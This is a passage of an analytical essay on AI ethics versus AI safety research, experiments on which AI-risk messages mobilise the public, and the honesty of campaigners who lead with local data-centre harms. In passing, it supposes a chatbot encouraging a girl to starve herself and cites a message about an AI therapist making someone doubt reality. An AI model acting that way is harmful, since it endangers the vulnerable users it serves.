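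Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, how to prevent misuse, and how weak regulation is. They overlap most directly, and also disagree, on how to teach human values to a machine. A quarter of the bridging papers and over a third of the confronting papers dealt with a safety technique for doing this, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers apply the technique to ethical questions, such as whose values a system should follow. Confronting papers express doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.

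AI ethics and AI safety hardly engage with each other on engineering. About a fifth of disengaged papers were about making systems robust, for example against people who try to trick them, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confronting papers were. Yet the safeguards affect one another. A filter that removes toxic language can make a model work worse for marginalised groups, so a safety team might create a fairness problem without noticing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying such conflicts systematically.

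They look only for problems that the fields share, and leave the communities and their worldviews to sociologists and anthropologists. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* provides some evidence about the communities from co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these.

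A study of co-authorship found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other in a chain of co-authors. If the field labels in the same network were assigned at random, the figure would be 21.5 per cent, so the gap is real but not enormous.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes from one field to the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the field labels. Most of the concentration comes from having a few very well-connected authors, whatever their subject. The study also found that 51 per cent of the authors it mapped had used terms from both fields in their papers.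 Using a word like "fairness" doesn't make someone an ethics researcher, but the divide seems to run mainly between specialists, with many people in the middle.

Neither study measured worldviews. Two people can write a paper together about benchmarks and disagree completely about extinction.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

People in AI ethics often say that focusing on catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Lennard (2026) repeated the charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Lennard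 argues that, whatever the executives believe, talking about extinction conveniently lets them avoid discussing known harms.

Two other events explain the timing at least as well. The public had just learned about the attack on Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned in protest at the danger. But the rest of Lennard's charge doesn't depend on timing, and parts of it can be tested. Talk of catastrophe could distract readers, newspaper editors, grantmakers, or legislators.

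*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some British. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

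The threatening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

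One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third experiment, which was larger, showed no significant difference, and people who had read about extinction gave slightly higher ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few odd results will turn up by chance, so one that didn't repeat is weak evidence of distraction.

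The result of these experiments is easy to overstate. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says they show that the distraction claim "simply is not true", and quotes Hoes stating the result almost as flatly. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the narrower claim that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, and this fits the evidence better.

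The experiments couldn't test whether talk of catastrophe diverts money, laws or press coverage. Participants rated each worry separately, so they could give them all the top score, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose what to fund. The researchers also chose the headlines, so the experiments don't show whether an editor who runs a story about extinction drops one about wrongful arrests. Participants read five headlines once, so the results may not apply to people who have heard about extinction for three years.

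Institutions' actions offer evidence both for and against the distraction charge. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after company heads and scientists had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and it still covered discrimination, privacy and workers. But Phillips notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has moved from evaluating ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Phillips mentions this to show that officials take the danger seriously, but it is also what we would expect if the distraction charge were true. To test the charge properly, researchers could track budgets, bills and front pages for several years and see whether present harms get less attention when extinction is in the news. They would have to allow for general interest in AI, which probably increases coverage of both.

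### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

A related charge is that warnings of catastrophe are advertising. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits the companies that sell it. Vinsel was writing about critics, but others now apply the word to warnings from inside the industry. One example is *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for a British campaign against AI's harms. A company that invents a danger to sell its product is lying, whereas a critic can help the company by accident, without any dishonesty.

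The suggestion of lying is easier to test. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) separates three motives that cynics propose for talking about danger: it makes the product sound powerful, it distracts from present harms, and it might persuade governments to let only a few big companies build AI. Alexander answers that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Some company employees have given up large sums to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei discussed the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

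This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show that every executive is always sincere. An executive who was honestly afraid in 2013 can still notice in 2026 that his fear is good for business. Alexander also overreaches once, in saying that Geoffrey Hinton had no connection with a major AI company. Hinton worked for Google until he quit to speak freely.

Phillips replies that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, there really was a wolf. The technology industry has raised plenty of false hopes, including cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and predictions of doom have failed before. These are reasons to examine the evidence carefully, not to dismiss the warnings without examining it. Phillips also lists people outside the industry who are worried, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. But Bailey warned about the banking system, which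 supports the claim that AI is dangerous, not the claim that it could kill everyone.

None of this refutes a more modest version of the charge. Bristow and colleagues list ways in which talk of extinction helps AI companies even if everyone means it. It makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and ambitious staff, and may lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. It can also draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. The evidence that companies gain overall is thin. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the September warnings, which suggests that the warnings didn't work as a sales pitch, although a few days of falling prices are weak evidence about the long run.

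Some people in AI ethics would like AI safety to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. A safety campaigner could do this without giving up her beliefs. She might tell an audience, "The companies may profit from this warning, so don't take their word for it, or mine. Look at what their systems did." That would give people who already suspect a sales pitch more reason to listen to her.

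## What experiments show about which concerns move people

Campaigners have argued for years about whether to talk to the public about jobs or extinction, mostly without knowing how the public would respond. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, said in a proposal on the funding site Manifund that research on how to mobilise people about AI was virtually non-existent. Several groups have since run tests, and present harms have usually moved people more than extinction has. But most of these tests compared one worry with another. Hardly anyone has tested whether people who start out worried about a present harm go on to worry about catastrophe, as campaigners who link the two often hope.

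### Choosing between messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

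Each participant saw each message about 3.3 times (15 × 4 ÷ 18), so each message had roughly 3,500 chances to be picked as best or worst. Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than those on any other theme. Existential risk had the lowest average score and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, which means people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

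This method ranks messages well but can't show how well any of them work. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages would have scored badly even if all 18 had moved people strongly. There was no control group, and participants didn't have to sign anything, such as a petition. The researchers attribute the low score for extinction to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and their difficulty relating to things they have never experienced, but acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI.

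People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* has four authors, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk. The paper names no funder. The authors want a public movement and believe that catastrophic risks are real, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last.

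### Worry, willingness and signatures

Social Change Lab's trial, published in March 2026, came closer to measuring action. The lab registered its plan in advance and tested eleven AI harms by having 3,467 British adults read about them. It then measured the participants' willingness to act and gave them a real petition for AI regulation, which over a quarter signed. In published summaries, environmental harm scores 100 on an index of willingness to act, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

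The highest score is exactly 100, so the index was probably scaled to the top result. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act, or that extinction put people off.

People were most worried about one harm but most willing to act on another. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the lab found autonomous weapons the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter by academics, infers from this that AI-enabled warfare is the issue most likely to start protests. But environmental harm came first on willingness to act. Someone may be terrified of autonomous weapons and have no idea what to do about them, but they can oppose a planned data centre by going to a meeting or complaining to a councillor.

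Job loss shows the same gap. People often mention it first when asked what worries them about AI, yet it scored well below environmental harm. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics and thought it was up to them to retrain.

The British and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the American test had no environmental message. Messages about job loss beat messages about extinction in both countries. The order of the other harms could easily differ between countries or years. The results also depend on how each message was written, and another writer's message about jobs might have done better or worse.

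In the British trial, anger reportedly predicted action, while anxiety did not. But *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach, 2025) found that although outrage helped petitions spread, among petitions that had spread equally far, those expressing more outrage had fewer signatures. Petitions that expressed a sense of agency or a shared identity had more.

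Party politics may also discourage people from acting on concerns about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and counted their signatures on Change.org petitions. They found little knowledge of AI and automation and widespread pessimism, and concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If that is right, a harm that moves people in a neutral survey may move fewer of them once one party has taken up the issue.

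It isn't clear who paid for the British trial. Social Change Lab had asked for $52,750 for a wider project that included message tests in both Britain and the United States. Its listed general funders over the previous 12 months include the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. A reader might suspect bias because a climate funder supports a group that finds the environment the most mobilising issue. Random assignment and a registered plan leave less room for bias, but they don't prevent the lab from writing a better text about the environment than about extinction.

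People who disagree about AI risk have drawn similar conclusions from the trial. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes what appears to be the same study and agrees that the extinction message has largely failed. He objects to organisations testing for whatever will turn people against AI, a complaint about the campaigners' honesty rather than the data.

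### Why polls look so different

Polls suggest that the public cares about losing control of AI, though these message tests alone might suggest otherwise. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Eighty-four per cent agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Democrats and Republicans differed by no more than five points on any of these.

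These three questions made agreement easy. Survey participants tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch. The survey mentioned no drawbacks and didn't explain how the switch would work. The institute also asked people to choose between policies, and the majorities were smaller but still large. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight ways of asking about it.

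Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. When voters had to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections, only 38 per cent did. A campaigner could truthfully report either number, but the two would give readers very different ideas of what Americans want.

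Pollsters also raise subjects that people might never have raised themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9 per cent of British adults would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons. In Quinnipiac's American poll of 2026, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The polls differ in country, year and question, so their results can't be compared precisely. But a person can honestly tell a pollster that she is concerned about AI and extinction, then not think about it again until someone else asks.

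So a politician could take the June poll as permission to regulate, since few voters seem likely to punish her for it. But the poll gives her much less reason to expect that voters would reward her for regulating, or write to her if she did nothing.

### Making catastrophe believable

The low scores for extinction came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and some later evidence suggests that a better argument can make catastrophe more persuasive. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show their reactions. The report doesn't give the number of participants or say who paid for the research.

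The script began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then covered emerging problems, followed by future ones in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI threatens humanity by itself. It ended with six measures, including government tests, a compulsory "kill switch" and stronger limits on chip exports.

In the first round, the script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change made the script considerably more persuasive and that warnings about future problems no longer seemed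 like fearmongering.

The result suggests that a real incident persuades people better than a rich man's prediction, but the second script differed in other ways too. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked, with a claim that AI is dehumanising. It also told a story where the first script had cited authorities, and stories may work better even when they are invented. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories with an identifiable victim raised concern about AI more than statistics did. Testing how much the truth of the Hugging Face story mattered would require comparing it with an equally vivid story that participants knew was fiction.

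Other attempts to raise concern have produced mixed results. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79 per cent then reported being more concerned. But people in such a study can guess which answer the researcher wants. It is safer to compare how worried people say they are in a group that has read the material and a group that hasn't.

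Menon and Zhang found that a nearer date for the arrival of job-threatening AI did not make people more worried. This counts against the idea that campaigners need only convince the public that time is short. The null result is hard to interpret, though, since people may have ignored the date because it didn't matter to them or because they didn't believe it.

### From one worry to the other

None of the message tests followed people for long enough to tell whether concern about a present AI harm more often leads to concern about catastrophe or ends once the harm is addressed. For example, a father might join a campaign because a chatbot encouraged his daughter to starve herself. A year later, he might fear that more capable systems will escape human control, or he might have left the campaign because the company added the age limit he thought its chatbot needed.

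The closest thing to evidence is Social Change Lab's trial, in which reading about AI-enabled warfare reportedly raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. If so, worry about one AI risk can lead to worry about another, perhaps because people can see from a weapon how AI might kill them. But autonomous weapons are already closely related to mass death, so a text about redundancies or bias might not have the same effect. We also can't tell from this result whether the extra concern lasted until the following week.

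Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether stories about extinction reduce concern about present harms, and found that they don't. Their experiments offer less evidence on whether stories about present harms affect concern about extinction. Polls in which the same people hold both worries can't show that one worry led to the other, because distrust of technology companies may have caused both.

Engagious designed its script on the theory that raising present concerns would make warnings about the future more credible. Its focus groups can't confirm this, because the script always put present problems first. Conservatives in the first round heard about jobs and children and still didn't find the case for catastrophe convincing. That is some evidence against the theory, or at least against the idea that starting with present harms is enough.

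In the first round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants a kill switch may not need to persuade anybody that AI could cause human extinction. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules well.

But people in a focus group can agree to a measure without giving anything up. If a bill contained both a kill switch and a local vote on data centres, and its sponsors had to drop one, someone who supported the bill because of her electricity costs would presumably keep the vote. To learn whether people who don't fear catastrophe would defend measures against it, researchers need to make them give something up.

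Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws requiring safety tests, outside audits and whistleblower protection, which could later help prevent a catastrophe. Their argument doesn't depend on individuals changing their minds. They compare this route to how air quality, wildlife and energy security came to be treated as one issue, "the environment". They call the route "contingent" and warn that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans that leave the government no better able to deal with anything larger. Historians of regulation could investigate how often that happens, which a survey can't measure.

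### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test directly whether reading about a present AI harm leads people to worry about catastrophe. They would randomly assign participants to six groups and have each group read two short texts. Some texts would be on unrelated topics, perhaps gardening, so that everyone reads for the same length of time.

| First text | Second text |
|---|---|
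| Gardening | Gardening |
| Job loss | Gardening |
| Gardening | Catastrophe |
| Job loss | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe | Job loss |
| Job loss | Catastrophe, plus an explanation of how job loss could lead to it |

The control group reads only about gardening. If people who read about job loss and gardening fear catastrophe more than the control group does, worry about job loss has spread to catastrophe, which neither text mentioned. If the catastrophe text has a stronger effect after the job loss text than after the gardening text, reading about present harms makes people more receptive to warnings about catastrophe. Reversing the job loss and catastrophe texts would show whether the order matters. The last group would show whether explaining a link between the two subjects adds anything to presenting them together.

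Afterwards, participants would rate their worry about each danger and choose whether to sign two real petitions, one to protect workers and one to limit the most powerful AI systems. They would also divide a small bonus between charities working on each problem, so that giving more to one would leave less for the other. The researchers should repeat the experiment with child safety, the environment and bias in place of job loss, and use several texts on each subject so that the result doesn't depend on one clumsy message.

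The researchers also need to ask participants what they think they read. One question might be whether the texts said that job loss would help to cause a catastrophe, that both had the same cause, or only that both were problems. Some people who read about job loss and then catastrophe, with no explanation, may remember a causal claim that nobody made. If many do, campaigners who place the two side by side are giving their audience a false impression, whatever they intend. (Whether that makes them dishonest depends on more than the survey could show.)

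Everyone should get a second survey several months later, preferably one that seems unconnected to the first. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation had disappeared within five to ten months, and the effect of a short text may well fade faster.

The follow-up makes the experiment expensive. Suppose 25 per cent of people sign the petition on powerful AI after reading about gardening and catastrophe, and 30 per cent after reading about job loss and catastrophe. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, each group needs about 1,250 people:

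(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

Six groups would therefore need 7,500 people in total. If the difference shrinks to two points by the follow-up, each group would need about 7,500 people, or 45,000 in all, before allowing for those who don't reply. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. At that price, 45,000 would cost about $370,000. Researchers could save most of this by following up only the two or three groups that matter most.

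Even a large survey experiment can't reproduce a year of meetings among people who have come to trust one another. A child-safety charity could run a more realistic test on its own supporters, as long as it told them it was trying out different newsletters. It could send articles about catastrophic risk to a random half of its mailing list and its usual articles to the other half. A year later, it could compare how many people in each half had written to a legislator about powerful AI systems and how many had unsubscribed.

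## When campaigners lead with a concern that is not their own reason

Suppose a woman is afraid that AI will wipe out humanity, and she has read that messages about the environment move people much more than messages about extinction. A company wants to build a data centre, a warehouse full of the computers that train and run AI, outside her town. At the council meeting she tells her neighbours that it will raise their electricity bills. She has checked that this is true, but she doesn't tell them that she would oppose the building even if it halved their bills.

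Whether she is deceiving them depends on what else she says and on what they go on to trust her with.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the most widely accepted definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. By this definition, a campaigner who sincerely repeats a false figure about water is not lying, but one who invents a figure is, even if it turns out to be right.

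People can also deceive by saying something true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this paltering. The woman at the council meeting would be lying if she said, "I'm only here because of my bill." She would be paltering if she said, "My bill went up by $30 last winter," to make her neighbours think that was why she had come.

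In fact she only left her reason out. On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. But an omission can still deceive. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion.

Many people feel that misleading someone is not as bad as lying to them. The philosopher Jennifer Saul disagrees in her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Defenders of the common view say that a misled listener shares the responsibility because she draws the false conclusion herself. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty because his victim walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer finds the comparison unsettling, since a mugging victim doesn't have to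 do anything, whereas a listener has to form the belief. That difference is real, but it does little to excuse a campaigner who chose her words so that listeners would form that belief. In Webber's (2023) summary of Saul's case, lying and misleading need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in means.

Carelessness can mislead people too. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, describes a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 cases are falling. He knows there is a shortage of tests but doesn't think about how the public will interpret the figure. Saul calls this negligent misleading, and she expects more care from officials and journalists than from a bartender chatting to a friend. By that standard, a campaign group with a research staff is negligent if it copies a water statistic from social media, though a worried neighbour might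 not be. A group would also be negligent if it learned that its audiences mistook "jobs, then extinction" for a causal claim and kept pairing the two without explanation.

### Would the message survive an explanation?

A useful test is whether a message would still work if the audience knew why the speaker had chosen it. Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter test of publicity for politics in 1795. A doctor worried about a patient's heart might talk instead about how much his grandchildren dislike the smell of his cigarettes. If the patient later found out why, he would probably laugh and still have a reason to quit smoking. But if an oil company secretly paid for a leaflet about the dangers of nuclear power, readers who found out would want to check every claim in it, because they had taken it for a disinterested warning.

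The test shows whether a speaker is relying on concealment, but it can go wrong. An audience might reject a sound argument about electricity bills just because they think anyone who fears extinction is a crank. Or an audience angry with a company might cheer a false claim even after hearing why the speaker made it. So the speaker also has to ask whether what she says is true, and whether the audience would have a fair reason to mind.

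It is usually honest for campaigners to choose which concern to mention first, because listeners know that speakers don't have time to say everything. A union organiser who cares most about pensions may start with the broken heating because everyone in the room is cold. She hasn't claimed that heating matters most to her, and the workers can decide whether they want it repaired without knowing her priorities.

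Her priorities begin to matter when other people rely on them. Suppose the company offers to pay the town's electricity bills for 20 years. Most of the neighbours would accept, but the woman who fears extinction would refuse any offer. If they chose her as their negotiator because they thought she wanted what they want, they could lose the deal because she hadn't told them why she opposed the building. She didn't deceive them by talking about bills, but she would if she took the job without telling them her reason.

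### The opposition to data centres

American campaigners faced this choice in 2026, because the largest popular movement against the AI industry was mostly not about AI safety. In June, Teirstein and Yoder reported in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that more than 800 groups in 49 states were opposing some 1,500 planned data centres. In the first three months of the year, at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were stalled or blocked. A Gallup poll found that 70 per cent of Americans, including 63 per cent of Republicans, opposed AI data centres in their area.

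Opinion had changed quickly. In August 2025, voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them, but by May 2026, 71 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour. Andy Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, cites these two polls by the news site Heatmap in a post where he doubts that China had much to do with the change.

State governments responded with limits on new data centres. In July, New York became the first state to block new large data centres, for up to a year, though it had hardly any to begin with (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first to ban their construction*, 2026). The order covers those using at least 50 megawatts (Brookings, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*). In August, the Republican governor of Texas froze approvals for data centres seeking to connect to the grid until the state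 had completed an audit (Truth on the Market, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, 2026).

The opponents' own reasons are mostly local. Teirstein and Yoder list electricity bills, scarce water, noise, land, tax breaks and distrust of technology companies and their owners. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Donald Trump won nearly 80 per cent of the vote, residents worry about the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, banned data centres to protect their air, water and health. Some people come to meetings because of existential fears about AI, but they seem to be a small minority. According to Masley, very few opponents raised anything related to AI safety when Heatmap invited them to explain their views in their own words.

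A safety campaigner who joins one of these groups doesn't have to persuade its members of anything, because they already have their own reasons. But she may be tempted to count them as supporters of her cause, or to repeat whatever they say because it is useful.

Senator Sanders wrote both kinds of reason into one bill. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, proposed in March, would stop all construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws. Those laws would have to prevent job losses from AI, ensure that new data centres didn't raise anyone's electricity bill, and make the government review AI products before their release to protect workers' wellbeing, civil rights and "the future of humanity". The act also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe us out. Anyone who supports it because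 of electricity prices can find out in a few minutes that Sanders is also worried about extinction.

### Karpf's bank shot

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, supports the local fights over data centres for a reason few of the neighbours would give. In *The Data Center Bankshot*, he says that energy use wouldn't make his top ten worries about AI. He was answering the columnist David Wallace-Wells, who had called data centres a distraction and doubted that fighting over sites would do anything about a few rich men designing a future in which most people are obsolete.

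Karpf answers that the fights can hurt the industry indirectly. He thinks AI companies depend on investors who believe that the future is arriving fast. Local opposition slows construction, which delays new products and confident announcements. Investors then lose faith, the financial bubble bursts, and the executives lose much of their political power, which would give the public more say over AI. He prefers zoning to other methods because local officials may listen, whereas he expects nothing from Congress. He compares this to victims of deepfake pornography who complain to a platform about copyright because platforms act faster on copyright claims than on harassment.

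The strategy works only if every step does, and the first is doubtful. Schneier and Sanders (2026) observe in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that opponents mostly defeat speculative projects at an early stage, many of which might never have gone ahead anyway. (Sanders is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) In Saline, Michigan, a township of 3,000 people, officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, forced a settlement and went ahead. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers Until Public Protections Are in Place* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. The $130 billion in stalled or blocked projects therefore does not mean that $130 billion of computing power will go unbuilt.

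Karpf is open about his aim, and he thinks the neighbours' reasons are good ones, so he isn't asking anyone to believe something he doubts. But his aim could still matter to some of them. He wants the bubble to burst soon, in a crash like the one in 2000, which he thinks would be better than another 2008. A retired neighbour with her savings in technology shares might gladly help him protect the town's water but object to helping him bring about a crash. If he asked her to campaign with him, he should tell her that he hopes for one.

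### Starting with nearer harms

Other people fear extinction but would still begin public conversations with a concern closer to people's daily lives. They can point to the difference in participation. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, held what was then its biggest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came, while more than 1,800 people in one small Pennsylvania town signed a petition against a data centre. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, so the comparison favours the petition, but the difference fits what the message tests found.

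They also expect people to learn more over time. A mother who is alarmed by her son's chatbot may ask why the company can't just make it safe. The answer is that nobody knows how to make these systems behave reliably, which is also a large part of the case for fearing more powerful ones. Nobody has tricked her if she hears this because she asked.

A narrow concern can openly grow into a broader one, as it did in British online safety law. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm material online, and her father campaigned for platforms to take responsibility. His campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than self-harm. But he led with his own reason, so we can't infer from his success how the public would have reacted to a campaigner who used Molly's death to promote some other aim.

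Campaigners who start with present harms can be completely honest if the harms are real and they are willing to discuss their other concerns. Problems arise when the argument based on present harms is weak and the campaigner knows it.

### Masley's refusal to repeat weak claims

Masley is known for correcting false claims about AI's use of water and energy. He is also afraid of advanced AI, and readers ask him why he doesn't go along with the backlash against AI for the sake of safety. In his essay he answers that he is unsure what effect the backlash will have, but suspects it is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety.

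Masley doubts that local campaigns against data centres slow the dangerous part of AI work. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as he knows, no local campaign has blocked one of these. Most of the data centres that towns reject would have run existing models for the public. Blocking them makes AI slower and more expensive to use, but companies go on training more powerful systems. Masley cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Even this assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centres in another state. Masley doesn't show the calculation, so readers can't check how the result depends on the choice of state, but even a delay ten times longer would be only about four days.

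Masley also fears that data centres will use up the public's attention. If one candidate wants to ban them and another wants strict rules for the most powerful models, he expects voters to see the first as tougher on AI. Once a politician has passed a moratorium, she has "done something about AI", and a colleague who proposes rules for models has to explain why the state needs a second law. Writers with other politics share some of this worry. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut that won't give the public democratic control of AI.

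Masley admits that the prediction is speculative, and the evidence is mixed. New York adopted a law on the most powerful models in December 2025 and paused data centres seven months later, so a state can do both. But because the model law came first, we can't tell from New York whether a moratorium makes later rules less likely. Senator Sanders's bill would deal with the problem directly, since construction could restart only after Congress had required reviews of AI products. Masley also says he could be badly wrong if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls. The bill comes close to that, since it would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

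The rest of his case is about honesty. He thinks false environmental claims make the danger harder to understand. Someone who believes a chatbot wastes shocking amounts of energy to produce rubbish will find it hard to believe the same technology could become powerful enough to threaten her. If she refuses to use it, she won't see it improving either.

He gives the example of a misleading news story whose headline described a data centre guzzling water and taps running dry. The story was about the building's construction, not its normal water use. A hurried reader would almost certainly get the wrong idea, so on Saul's definitions the headline was at best negligent.

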